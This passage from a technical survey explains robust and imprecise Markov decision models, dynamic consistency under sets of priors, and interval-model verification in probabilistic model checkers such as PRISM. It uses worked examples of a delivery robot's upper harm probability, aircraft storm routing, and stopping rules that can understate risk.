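Imprecise Markov chains have the same structure. *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) attaches a credal set to every point in the tree of possible runs, and this set depends only on the current state and possibly the time. The paper uses upper expectations, where Ē(f) is the highest expected value of a quantity f under any distribution in the set. If f is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, Ē(f) is the upper harm probability.

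For a single distribution, the law of iterated expectations states that E(f) = E(E(f | X₁)), where X₁ is the first observation. We can therefore calculate the expectation at each later point and average backwards, a method that De Cooman and colleagues trace to Christiaan Huygens in the seventeenth century. The corresponding law for imprecise Markov chains is

Ē(f) = Ē(Ē(f | X₁)),

which holds because nature can choose from each credal set independently. For an arbitrary set of distributions, we can only be sure that

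Ē(f) ≤ Ē(Ē(f | X₁)),

because the right-hand side allows a different worst model after each observation. With a shared p, the left side is 0.25 for the robot that continues and the right side is 0.81. A step-by-step calculation can therefore overstate the upper harm probability but never understate it.

Only the credal sets have the Markov property here. In a stationary chain, nature faces the same credal set whenever the process returns to a state, but the distribution it picks from that set may depend on the whole history. De Cooman and colleagues show that the credal set for the state after n steps often converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting point, under a weaker condition than Hartfiel used for Markov set-chains.

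### Is dynamic consistency a demand of reason?

Bayes' rule guarantees dynamic consistency with a single prior, but a set of priors forces a trade-off. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes three attractive properties, of which a theory can fully have only two: generality, the freedom to use any set of priors; consequentialism, which means that choices depend only on what can still happen; and dynamic consistency. Requiring the set to be rectangular sacrifices generality to keep the other two.

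Software that decides whether a robot may run shows what the alternatives mean in practice. Before the start and again at the checkpoint, it calculates the upper harm probability of each option and selects the option with the lowest value. It permits a run only if this value is at most a limit λ.

Re-checking at the checkpoint without planning for it can push the upper harm probability above the limit. With a shared p and λ = 0.26, the software permits the run because continuing has a value of 0.25, but then aborts at the checkpoint. The policy the robot actually follows has an upper harm probability of 0.27.

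The outcome can be worse than an available alternative under every model. Suppose another route has no option to continue, and aborting there causes harm with probability 0.29. Its upper harm probability at the start is 0.261, so the software chooses the original route, planning to continue. When it later aborts instead, the probability of harm is 0.3p rather than 0.29p, which is higher for every p. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an example with this structure to argue that worst-case reasoning over sets leads to irrational behaviour. Siniscalchi agrees that such planning is irrational, but attributes this to the failure to anticipate one's own later choices.

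If the software accounts for aborting at the checkpoint, it can assign the run its correct value of 0.27 from the beginning. Siniscalchi defends this approach, called consistent planning. But the designers could then lower the bound to 0.25 by removing the second check and letting the robot continue. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard a preference for removing the check as an absurd aversion to information, like that of a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data.

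Siniscalchi replies that information still has positive value, but that deciding later also has a drawback, because it removes the ability to commit to a plan. The example supports this, since the second check only confirms that the robot has arrived, which the plan already took into account. If the check also measured p exactly, the robot could continue whenever p was above 0.7 and abort otherwise. The upper harm probability at the start would then fall to 0.21, so the check would be worth keeping.

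**Committing to the initial plan.** The bound of 0.25 is valid for the whole run if the robot does continue. The software must then let it continue at the checkpoint, even though the upper harm probability from there is 0.90. This may be acceptable to someone responsible for thousands of runs with the same p who cares about the total number of accidents, but it is hard to justify to the people on the walkway. Commitment also has to be possible, and Epstein and Schneider developed their theory for situations where it is not.

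*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps both generality and dynamic consistency by making the update depend on the original plan. After an observation, it applies Bayes' rule only to the priors that leave that plan optimal. In the checkpoint example, this drops every p below 0.7, so continuing has an upper harm probability of 0.30 and is no worse than aborting. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for such updates.

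The remaining range depends on the available options as well as the evidence. If aborting caused harm with probability 0.27 instead of 0.30, its value at the start would be 0.243, and the plan would be to abort. The software could then keep the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 in its assumptions about the grip.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They also show that a sunk cost can lead such a decision maker to choose differently in two situations with the same future. Siniscalchi answers that dependence on the past is the tradeoff this approach makes for consistency. That is coherent as a theory of choice, but it is a serious defect for bounding harm, because the 0.30 at the checkpoint is a valid bound only if p is at least 0.7, which no observation has established.

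With the rectangular hull, the software assigns the run a value of 0.27, plans to abort, and does so. If aborting were impossible, it would assign the run a value of 0.81 and reject it under any limit below that, even though the upper harm probability with a shared p is only 0.25.

Even with a rectangular set, a run permitted at the start can fail the same limit later. With λ = 0.28, the software permits the run at 0.27, but at the checkpoint the best available option has a value of 0.30. Dynamic consistency preserves the ranking of plans, but their harm probabilities can still rise during the run. This also happens with exact probabilities, because the starting value averages over runs that go well and runs that go badly. A rule that re-checks the limit therefore needs to specify what the robot does when no option meets it.

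### Consistency relative to one order of information

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. The set in Epstein and Schneider's urn example is rectangular if we first learn whether the ball is red, but not if we first learn whether it is green. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, quoted by Ceron and Vergopoulos, argue that a theory of updating "should not selectively limit its scope" to convenient cases and ignore small changes in the information.

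Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that consistency concerns plans, and that people can plan only for contingencies they have in mind. He describes an investor in a company testing a drug. The usual argument against sets of priors assumes that she expects to learn only whether the drug performs badly. But she might also expect the company to publish full results, or to publish nothing. Her choice today then covers several possible later situations, and she can choose differently in one of them without contradicting her plan. Hill proves that if she and the analyst agree on exactly what she will learn and when, consistency restricts her to an essentially rectangular set.

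Hill's argument favours rectangular sets for a permission rule when the designers fix the schedule of checks and measurements in advance. In an MDP, the model sets the order of observations, because the software observes the state after each step. An unplanned inspection that reveals something about p is outside this order. The old bound still holds for the original policy, judged at the start, but decisions based on the new measurement are not guaranteed to be consistent.

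In some problems, a natural set already gives the same bound whether it is computed over the whole run or step by step. Gao, Arora and Huang (2022), in *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance*, study sets of random processes that lie close to a reference process. They measure closeness with the nested distance, which compares processes without using information from the future. When the random quantities at different stages are independent in the reference process, optimising against the worst process in the set is equivalent to solving a sequence of one-step worst-case problems. The resulting plan is time consistent, and the one-step calculation does not loosen the bound.

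## 2005: robust dynamic programming against a fixed or a changing nature

With a rectangular set, we can compute the worst case backwards, one step at a time. Two 2005 papers built a general theory of MDPs on this fact. Iyengar (2005) adapted the idea of rectangularity from Epstein and Schneider, while Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started from the errors in estimated transition probabilities. A review by Ou and Bi (2024), *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describes the two proposals as independent. Both papers also address whether nature must keep one transition function or can change it during the run, which affects what a computed bound means.

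### The robust Bellman equation

Let c(s, a, s′) be the cost of a transition and γ a discount factor below one. If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the lowest worst-case cost V(s) that a policy can achieve from state s satisfies

V(s) = minₐ max_p Σ p(s′) · (c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), where p ranges over U(s, a).

This is the robust Bellman equation. It adds a maximum over p, the inner problem, to Bellman's equation for ordinary MDPs. Iyengar (2002) proves that the robust equation has exactly one bounded solution in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the 2005 article.

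Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in every state, and we insert each into the right-hand side. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution, the results differ by at most γd, because an average of differences is never larger than the largest of them. Taking the maximum over p and then the minimum over a cannot increase this bound. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ. Because γ < 1, the update is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

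With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. The argument also gives a stopping rule. If the last round changed no value by more than δ, every value is within γδ/(1 − γ) of the solution, which is 9δ for γ = 0.9.

Satia and Lave had used many of these methods in 1973, but Iyengar points out that they did not show that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges, or prove explicitly that the solution of the equation is the best worst-case value. Iyengar also found that linear programming, a standard method for solving ordinary MDPs, does not carry over to robust ones because its natural robust counterpart is not a convex problem.

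### A game with two players

We obtain an optimal policy by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the minimum in the equation. This policy is stationary and deterministic. Randomising cannot help because nature chooses the worst distribution for each action separately. The worst case of a coin toss between two actions is therefore the average of their worst cases, which is never below the lower of the two.

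The equation describes a game. In state s, the policy picks an action a, and the game moves to the position (s, a). Nature then picks a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution.

When an uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different actions in a state, the worst case can depend on whether nature sees the action before choosing those probabilities. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with rewards, and their example can be adapted to harm. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where going left causes harm with probability x and going right causes harm with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the robot's choice before setting x, it can make the probability of harm 0.9 for either direction. If nature has to set x first, a robot that chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin causes harm with probability 0.5, whatever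 the value of x. This is why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets may have to randomise.

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature gains nothing from seeing the action, because it can choose transition probabilities separately for each action in advance. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, an earlier short version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, shows that the value of the game is the same whether the policy commits first, nature commits first or they alternate. For the delivery robot, if the policy first commits to going slow, nature can raise the harm probability to 6.29%. If nature first commits to the worst values in the table, going slow is still the best reply, and the harm probability is the same.

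### Routing an aircraft around a storm

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, applied the method to a simulated flight of 360 nautical miles at 480 knots. A storm may close a strip of airspace that crosses the direct route 160 miles from the start. The strip is 8 miles wide and extends 192 miles to either side of the route. The pilot receives a weather update every 15 minutes, or 120 miles, and knows for certain only the weather in the area the aircraft can reach before the next update. The pilot must therefore choose the first leg without knowing whether the strip will be open.

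The storm follows a two-state Markov chain. In the data, a storm persisted into the next 15 minutes in 80 of 100 cases, and clear weather turned stormy in 25 of 100. The ordinary MDP treats these frequencies as exact probabilities. The robust version allows every transition matrix in a likelihood region, which contains the matrices that fit the data nearly as well as the best estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer such regions to intervals because, they say, intervals can represent statistical error poorly and make policies very conservative.

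If the aircraft always avoids the strip, as was common practice, the delay is 51.5% of the direct flight. The ordinary MDP policy reduces this to 8.02% if the estimated probabilities are exactly right. When the probabilities may be wrong, its delay is at least 25.1%, and the robust policy's delay is almost 10% lower than the ordinary policy's. The robust computation took 8.32 seconds and the ordinary one took 3.83.

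These figures come from one scenario with one storm. They measure delay rather than harm, because the model keeps the aircraft out of active storms by giving them a very high penalty. The example still shows how quickly a policy can lose its advantage when its probabilities are slightly wrong.

The example also assumes fixed storm probabilities when it builds the likelihood region from data, but its algorithm lets nature choose new probabilities at every update.

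### Static and dynamic nature

In the static model, nature keeps one transition function for the whole run, while in the dynamic model it may pick a new distribution from U(s, a) each time the policy takes action a in state s. Iyengar uses the terms static and dynamic; Nilim and El Ghaoui call them stationary and time-varying uncertainty. A robot's unknown mass fits the static model, while the dynamic model better fits gusts of wind.

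A dynamic nature can always repeat its earlier choices, so its worst case is at least as bad as a static nature's. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore solve the dynamic game to get a valid upper bound for the static problem, which seems hard to solve over a finite horizon. They still estimate the uncertainty set under the static assumption, because confidence sets are much easier to derive for a process that does not change.

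For a stationary policy, an infinite horizon and discounted costs, this bound is exact. Iyengar proved the equality for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and the lecture notes of Grand-Clément give a short proof that treats nature as the decision maker:

1. Fix a stationary policy. Nature's current position is a state-action pair (s, a), and its available moves are the distributions in U(s, a).
2. If nature picks p, the next pair is (s′, a′) with probability p(s′) times the probability that the policy picks a′ in s′. Nothing else about the past matters, so nature faces an ordinary MDP in which it maximises the discounted cost.
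3. This MDP has an optimal stationary policy, which assigns one distribution to each state-action pair.
4. Because the set is rectangular, these distributions together form a transition function in the set. Static nature could have picked this function at the start, so it can do as much damage as dynamic nature.

The equality can fail for a policy with memory. Suppose a robot makes two trips and meets either a cart or a pedestrian on each. Nature can set the probability of a cart anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot's policy is careless with carts on the first trip and with pedestrians on the second, and each careless encounter causes harm with probability 0.5. Static nature must use the same probability on both trips, so it can make the probability of harm at most 0.5. Dynamic nature can send a cart first and then a pedestrian, which makes the probability of harm 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

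Iyengar states that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, since a policy with memory could learn the fixed probabilities during the run. But for discounted costs and (s,a)-rectangular sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui find that the best worst-case value is the same with and without memory. For the delivery robot, for example, even a policy that knows nature has fixed the worst values in the table cannot get below 6.29%, so a policy that has to learn them cannot either. Learning can still reduce harm under more favourable models.

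Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, caution that in general the best policy against static nature may need memory and is NP-hard to find. This matters for non-rectangular sets. For rectangular sets, they use the equality to replace the game with a series of ordinary MDPs. Their algorithm solves one model, searches the set for the transition function that is worst for the resulting policy, adds it to a list, and derives the next policy from the list. Until the search finds the true worst case, the computed value can understate the upper harm probability, so it is not a safe bound.

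### Harm within three steps

When only harm within a fixed number of steps counts, nature's best choice can depend on how many steps remain. The worst-case probability of harm can then differ between static and dynamic nature, even for a stationary policy.

In this example, the policy has no choices. From state s, the process stays at s with probability 0.5, and nature splits the remaining 0.5 between a and b. From a, the next step leads to harm with probability 0.5 and to safety otherwise. From b, the process always reaches harm in exactly two steps. We want the highest probability of harm within three steps, starting from s.

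For dynamic nature, let Vₙ be the highest probability of harm within n steps. From a, it is 0.5 if at least one step remains. From b, it is 1 if at least two steps remain and 0 otherwise. For s, we get

- V₁(s) = 0, because harm is more than one step away.
- V₂(s) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nature chooses a, because b would be too slow.
- V₃(s) = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. Nature chooses b, which now has enough time.

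Dynamic nature therefore uses b on the first step and switches to a if the process is still at s.

Static nature has to send the same share θ of the moving half to b at every step. There are three ways for harm to occur in time:

- The process moves to a on the first step and then to harm, with probability 0.5(1 − θ) × 0.5 = 0.25(1 − θ).
- It moves to b on the first step and reaches harm two steps later, with probability 0.5θ.
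- It stays at s once, then moves to a and to harm, with probability 0.5 × 0.5(1 − θ) × 0.5 = 0.125(1 − θ).

The total is 0.375 + 0.125θ, which is highest at θ = 1, where it equals 0.5.

Robust value iteration returns 0.625, because its n-step values are always those for dynamic nature. If the true probabilities are fixed, this is a valid bound but 25% too high. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state does not help, because each copy of s then has its own distribution, which gives static nature the freedom that dynamic nature had before. For the delivery robot, whose worst distributions are the same in every round, the static and dynamic values are equal at every horizon.

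The gap in the example shrinks as the horizon grows. It is 0.125 at three steps and halves with each further step, because the process becomes less likely to still be at s near the deadline. Without a deadline, the upper harm probability is 1 in both cases. For discounted costs, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove in general that the gap between the best worst-case values against static and dynamic nature goes to zero geometrically as the horizon grows, at a rate set by the discount factor.

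### Harm probability without discounting

The contraction argument fails when γ = 1, because an update no longer has to bring two guesses closer together. We don't need it for harm within a fixed number of steps, because Nilim and El Ghaoui's finite-horizon theorem does not require discounting. For harm with no deadline, we need a different argument, and the following one works for finite models with closed (s,a)-rectangular sets.

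The values Vₙ of robust value iteration never decrease and never exceed 1, so they converge to a limit V, which satisfies the equation. For every n, nature can make the probability of harm within n steps at least Vₙ, whatever the policy. No policy can therefore guarantee a harm probability below V.

A policy can also keep the probability of harm at or below V by always picking an action that attains the minimum in the equation for V. Whatever nature does, the expected value of V after the next step is then at most its current value, so the expected value of V at any later time is at most its starting value. Since V is 1 in the unsafe states and never negative, the probability that harm has occurred by any given time is at most the expected value of V at that time, and so at most the starting value. V is therefore the lowest upper harm probability against dynamic nature, and a stationary deterministic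 policy achieves it.

This argument proves convergence but gives no bound on its speed. For the delivery robot, convergence is fast because runs end quickly. Under any policy and any choice by nature, at most 0.95 × 0.26 = 24.7% of runs are still going after two steps, so every two rounds reduce the largest error by at least a factor of four. A model whose runs can last a long time has no such guarantee.

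Static and dynamic nature also give the same unbounded probability of harm in interval models. Taolue Chen, Tingting Han and Marta Kwiatkowska proved this for interval Markov chains in 2013, and Suilen and colleagues describe the result as similar to Iyengar's. It applies to any stationary deterministic policy in an interval MDP, because fixing the policy leaves an interval Markov chain. We can again see why by treating nature as the decision maker. Nature only needs to choose among the finitely many corners of each set Δ(s, a), so its problem is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. In such an MDP, a stationary policy is enough to maximise the probability of reaching harm. The delivery robot's bounds are therefore exact for both kinds of nature.

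Lower bounds of zero need extra care when we read the worst transition function off the equation. Suppose nature can keep a process at s with any probability from 0 to 1, and the rest of the probability leads to harm. The upper harm probability is 1. Staying at s with certainty also seems to be a solution, because it gives V(s) = 1 × V(s), but a process that stays at s forever never comes to harm. The condition on zeros in some definitions of interval MDPs rules out such cases.

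### What a changing nature can observe

The uncertainty sets above were rectangular from the outset. Grand-Clément considers what happens if nature can change its choice over time within an arbitrary set. The answer depends on what nature knows when it chooses:

- **The state and the action.** Nature may use any distribution that some member of the set assigns to this pair, whatever it used elsewhere. The set is then equivalent to its (s,a)-rectangular hull.
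- **Only the state.** Nature chooses the distributions for all actions in this state together, so links between actions survive. The set is then equivalent to its s-rectangular hull.
- **Only the past, not the current state.** At each step, nature has to choose a complete transition function from the set. Links between states survive within a step, but nature can still pick a different function at the next one.

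For discounted returns and a nature that observes at least the state, Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy's worst case equals its worst case over the fixed transition functions in the hull. Some stationary policy is also optimal, because there is nothing permanent to learn. For example, suppose a decision maker repeatedly guesses which of two actions leads to a good state. The first outcome reveals the answer if nature fixes it at the start, but if nature can change it, the best policy is to toss a fair coin every time.

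Nature can gain from changing its choice even when it does not see the current state. In another example, there are two states, and one transition function always leads to the first while another always leads to the second. The decision maker earns a reward whenever the state stays the same. By alternating between the two functions, nature reduces the total reward to zero, although every fixed mixture of them gives a positive reward.

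The robot that carries a load in two legs is a similar case. A changing nature can reach the hull's bound of 0.81 for continuing over the walkway under all three observation rules, so the engineers should use this bound if the grip could change that much between the legs, for instance because the gripper overheats.

Giving nature more freedom can make the problem easier to solve. Robust value iteration applies when nature can choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action, but finding the worst case over fixed transition functions is NP-hard in general when the set of allowed functions is not rectangular.

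## 2006 to 2026: probabilistic model checkers for interval models

Engineers who want to bound the probability of harm usually describe the system in the input language of a probabilistic model checker and state a property in a formal logic, rather than program robust value iteration themselves. The software builds the model and computes the probability that the property holds. PRISM, Storm and IntervalMDP.jl all accept interval models. Their results depend on when the iteration stops, and the usual stopping rule can produce a harm probability that is too low.

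### Interval Markov chains in verification

Bengt Jonsson and Kim Larsen introduced interval Markov chains in 1991 as specifications. The intervals represented the range of probabilities a designer would allow, rather than uncertainty about a finished system. For example, an interval of 0 to 0.02 for message loss allowed any loss rate in that range, and an implementation was correct if all its probabilities fell within the specified intervals.

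In 2006, Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha studied how to verify Markov chains whose transition probabilities are given as intervals, and distinguished two interpretations of them. In the first, nature is static, so the intervals describe a family of ordinary Markov chains, one of which is the true one. In the second, nature is dynamic, so the transition probabilities can vary within their intervals each time a state is visited.

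The two readings give the same upper probability of ever reaching harm, but they can disagree about statements that combine several probabilities. Suppose a robot at a fork goes left with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise goes right. Consider the statement that it goes left with probability at least 0.5 or goes right with probability at least 0.5. In the first reading, the statement is true because it holds in every Markov chain of the family. In the second, nature may choose separately for each half, setting left to 0.3 for the first and right to 0.3 for the second, so both halves fail and the statement is false.

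In 2008, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Sen and Thomas Henzinger extended both readings to properties of infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Their algorithms were inefficient in the worst case for both readings.

Alberto Puggelli and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for the second reading in 2013. It covers intervals and many other convex uncertainty sets. To see how it works, suppose we want the highest probability of harm under any policy and any choice by nature. We set V = 1 in the unsafe states and look for the smallest nonnegative V that satisfies

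V(s) ≥ Σ p(s′) · V(s′), for every action a and every p in U(s, a).

This would be a linear program if it didn't have infinitely many constraints, one for each distribution. By duality, the maximum of the right-hand side over p equals the minimum of a second optimisation problem, the dual, so we can replace all the constraints for one state and action with a few new variables and inequalities.

Suilen and colleagues explain that this approach works when the policy and nature optimise in the same direction. When they optimise in opposite directions, the problem is not convex, as Iyengar had found. For the delivery robot, the method therefore gives the worst policy's harm probability, 7.23%, rather than the best policy's, 6.29%. It can still verify a single policy, because there are then no actions to optimise.

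### Properties and automata

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds. F "collision" means that a collision happens at some point, and F≤3 "collision" that one happens within three steps. G means "always", and U means "until". Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, gives several examples from safety engineering:

- P≥0.999 [ F≤2 deploy ] requires an airbag to deploy within two steps with probability at least 0.999. The full property requires this whenever a trigger occurs.
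- Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ] asks for the highest probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard on the way.
- ¬hazard U (goal1 ∧ F goal2) requires a robot to reach one goal without passing through a hazard, and a second goal after that.

To check the third property, the software must record whether the robot has already visited the first goal. It does this with an automaton, a small machine that updates its state based on each step of the run. The product of the model and the automaton has one state for each combination of a system state and an automaton state.

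Suppose that the delivery robot's parcel breaks at the third disturbance, and that the engineers count a broken parcel as harm, along with a collision. The automaton counts disturbances, and robust value iteration on the product works backwards from the highest count:

- *After two disturbances*, another one breaks the parcel. The worst case is 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 for fast and 0.01 + 0.26 = 0.27 for slow, so fast is better.
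- *After one*, another disturbance leads to a recovery with a worst case of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.23 = 0.3455. Fast gives 0.0991 and slow gives 0.0998, so fast is still better.
- *At the start*, the first disturbance leads to a recovery with a worst case of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0991 = 0.2342. Fast gives 0.0768 and slow gives 0.0709, so slow is better.

Under the best policy, the robot goes slow until the first disturbance and fast after it, which gives an upper harm probability of 7.09%. Always going slow gives 7.30%. A policy based only on the robot's current state cannot achieve 7.09%, because the choice of speed depends on the number of disturbances so far.

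The product also lets nature choose different transition probabilities at different counts, which can loosen the bound if the true probabilities are fixed. Here nature's worst choices are the same at every count, so the bound is exact.

### The delivery robot in PRISM

PRISM gained support for interval models in version 4.8, which Parker (2023) announced in *PRISM 4.8*. The current version, according to PRISM's download page, is 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026. In the syntax of PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, an interval simply takes the place of a probability:

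```
mdp

module robot
  // 0 = moving, 1 = disturbed, 2 = collision, 3 = delivered
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [fast]    s=0 -> [0.01,0.03]:(s'=2) + [0.10,0.20]:(s'=1)
                 + [0.77,0.89]:(s'=3);
  [slow]    s=0 -> [0.005,0.01]:(s'=2) + [0.24,0.26]:(s'=1)
                 + [0.73,0.755]:(s'=3);
  [recover] s=1 -> [0.05,0.15]:(s'=2) + [0.85,0.95]:(s'=0);
  []        s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

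label "collision" = s=2;
label "delivered" = s=3;
```

Each command has an action name, a condition on the current state and a list of outcomes. The last command keeps the robot where it is after a collision or a delivery.

A query has to specify whether the policy and nature each minimise or maximise the probability. PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, in its section on properties, lists the policy first and nature second, so a "minmax" query finds the policy with the lowest upper probability of harm.

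| Query | Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pminmax=? [ F "collision" ] | 6.29% | least worst-case harm |
| Pminmax=? [ F<=3 "collision" ] | 5.12% | the same, within three steps |
| Pmaxmax=? [ F "collision" ] | 7.23% | harm if both the policy and nature are as bad as possible |
| Pminmin=? [ F "collision" ] | 1.66% | least best-case harm |
| Pmaxmin=? [ F "delivered" ] | 93.71% | highest guaranteed probability of delivery |

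Only the first two show how safe the robot can be made if the intervals are all we know. Using "minmin" instead of "minmax" would understate the bound by a factor of almost four.

The engineers can evaluate a particular policy by adding a second module that permits only that policy's actions. PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone* does this for a drone flying through a windy 5-by-6 grid. The intervals widen towards one side of the grid, by an amount that depends on a parameter e. The user can vary e to find the value at which a detour around an obstacle, through the less well-known part of the grid, stops being the better policy.

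When two modules move together, PRISM treats their intervals as independent and multiplies them, which can loosen a bound. Suppose two sensors fail independently, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Each of the four combined outcomes then gets the interval from 0.01 to 0.81. If harm occurs when exactly one sensor fails, the multiplied intervals allow a probability of harm as high as 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the other two outcomes. With independent sensors, the maximum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The bound is looser because the multiplied intervals also contain distributions in which the failures are correlated.

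### When to stop

For a property with a step limit, the software runs one round of robust value iteration per step, then stops. Without a step limit, the values approach the answer from below, so every value before convergence is too low. In the robot example, the fourth round gives 5.98%. If the maximum permitted probability were 6%, software that stopped there would approve a robot whose upper harm probability is 6.29%.

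Most tools stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. For ordinary MDPs, the default described in PRISM's *Solution methods and options* is a relative change of at most one part in a million. Suppose that at each step a system comes to harm with probability 0.0005, reaches safety with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventually coming to harm is 0.5. Under the default rule, the computation would stop after about 6,900 rounds and return 0.4995. The relative error is a thousand times the tolerance, because the many small changes that remain add up.

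PRISM labels the error of ordinary value iteration as "estimated", according to its manual, which gives users some warning of this. With interval iteration, an option for ordinary MDPs, PRISM prints a guaranteed error bound instead.

Interval iteration runs a second calculation from above. It starts with a value of 1 in every state that might lead to harm and applies the same update. These values can only fall, and they never drop below the true one. For the moving robot, the two calculations give:

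| Round | From below | From above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.2300 |
| 2 | 0.0490 | 0.2300 |
| 3 | 0.0512 | 0.0991 |
| 4 | 0.0598 | 0.0991 |
| 5 | 0.0603 | 0.0709 |
| 7 | 0.0623 | 0.0647 |
| 9 | 0.0628 | 0.0633 |

If the limit is 7%, the software can approve the robot after seven rounds, because the upper value is then 6.47%. If the limit is 6%, it can reject the robot after five rounds, because the lower value is already above 6%.

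Whether early stopping is dangerous depends on the query. If we ask for the guaranteed probability of delivery, iteration from below again gives a value that is too low, but this error is on the safe side. For this robot, one minus the computed value is a valid upper bound on the probability of harm after any number of rounds, because every run ends in either delivery or harm. The right-hand column lists these bounds.

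### Cycles that a run can follow for ever

Iteration from above can get stuck. If the robot has a third action, *wait*, which leaves it in the moving state with certainty, the minimum probability of harm is zero, because a robot that waits forever never collides. Iteration from below finds this immediately. In iteration from above, waiting only preserves the current upper value, so it never gives a lower value than going slow, and the upper value settles at 6.29% instead of converging to zero.

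The delivery query has the same problem. Its true value is still 93.71%, but waiting keeps the upper value at its initial 100% forever.

An end component is a set of states and some of their actions within which a policy can keep the run forever. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege showed how to deal with end components before the iteration starts, and in 2018 they published a version that covers interval MDPs. When the policy minimises harm, the algorithm assigns value zero to every state from which the policy can avoid harm with certainty. When the policy maximises the probability of reaching a goal, the algorithm merges each end component into one state and deletes the actions that stay inside it. For the robot, this only removes the wait action, and the upper value then falls to 93.71%.

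*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) extended the remedy to many other (s,a)-rectangular sets, including some with curved boundaries, and to total costs and long-run averages. It assumes that the sets are closed and that all distributions in a set allow the same next states, so nature cannot create or destroy an end component. Each round solves the inner problem directly, without first listing the corners of every uncertainty set as earlier software did. A set can have exponentially many corners.

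The new prototype is much faster than the older program. On a grid model called Frozen Lake, the older program took 26 seconds to compute a long-run average for a 10 by 10 grid and exceeded the 15-minute limit on a 15 by 15 grid. The new prototype solved the 15 by 15 grid in 2 seconds and a 100 by 100 grid in 12 seconds. Part of the gap may come from the programming languages, since the older program is in Python and the new one is in Java.

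The comparison with PRISM shows what a guarantee costs. All four models have intervals, and the prototype computed each answer to a guaranteed precision of one in a million:

| Model | States | Prototype, with guarantee | PRISM, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

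PRISM's results agreed with the prototype's on these models, so PRISM's stopping rule did not lead to wrong results here, but confirming this required the second calculation. The guarantee at most roughly doubled the computation time.

The prototype saves time by guessing. It iterates from below until the values have nearly settled, raises them slightly, and applies one more round to the raised values. If none of them increases, they are upper bounds, because further rounds can only lower them and they can never fall below the least solution. After eight rounds, the robot's lower values are 0.0628 at moving and 0.2030 at disturbed. Suppose we guess 0.064 and 0.205. Another round gives

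- moving, slow: 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.205 = 0.0633
- disturbed: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.064 = 0.2044.

Both values have fallen, which proves that going slow has an upper harm probability of at most 6.4%.

The two guessed numbers also serve as a certificate, because anyone can check the bound by repeating this one round, without trusting the software that produced the numbers or knowing how long it ran. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed certificates of this kind for ordinary MDPs. Engineers who use PRISM can make such a certificate for an interval model by exporting the values of all states, rounding them up a little, and verifying one round with a separate program.

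### Intervals that include zero

A lower bound of zero can change a result completely, because it lets nature remove a transition. Suppose a robot waits at a door that opens at each step with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Nature can choose 0 at every step, so the guaranteed probability of getting through is 0. If the lower bound is 0.001 instead, the guaranteed probability is 1, because the door almost surely opens eventually. If the door has never opened, no amount of data can distinguish an opening probability of zero from a sufficiently small positive one.

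Meggendorfer and colleagues state that PRISM's method for interval models works only if every possible transition has a positive lower bound. PRISM's drone tutorial meets this condition by replacing any lower bound below 0.0001 with 0.0001.

This replacement can change the bound on harm drastically. Suppose that at each step a machine leaves a danger zone with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and comes to harm there with probability 0.00001. With a lower bound of zero, the machine in the worst case stays in the zone until it comes to harm, so the upper harm probability is 100%. With a lower bound of 0.0001, it is 0.00001 / 0.00011, or 9.1%. The 9.1% bound is valid only if the engineers have reason to believe that the machine leaves with a probability of at least 0.0001 at each step. The replacement is safest where the new lower bound is far below every other probability that matters, including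 those of rare accidents.

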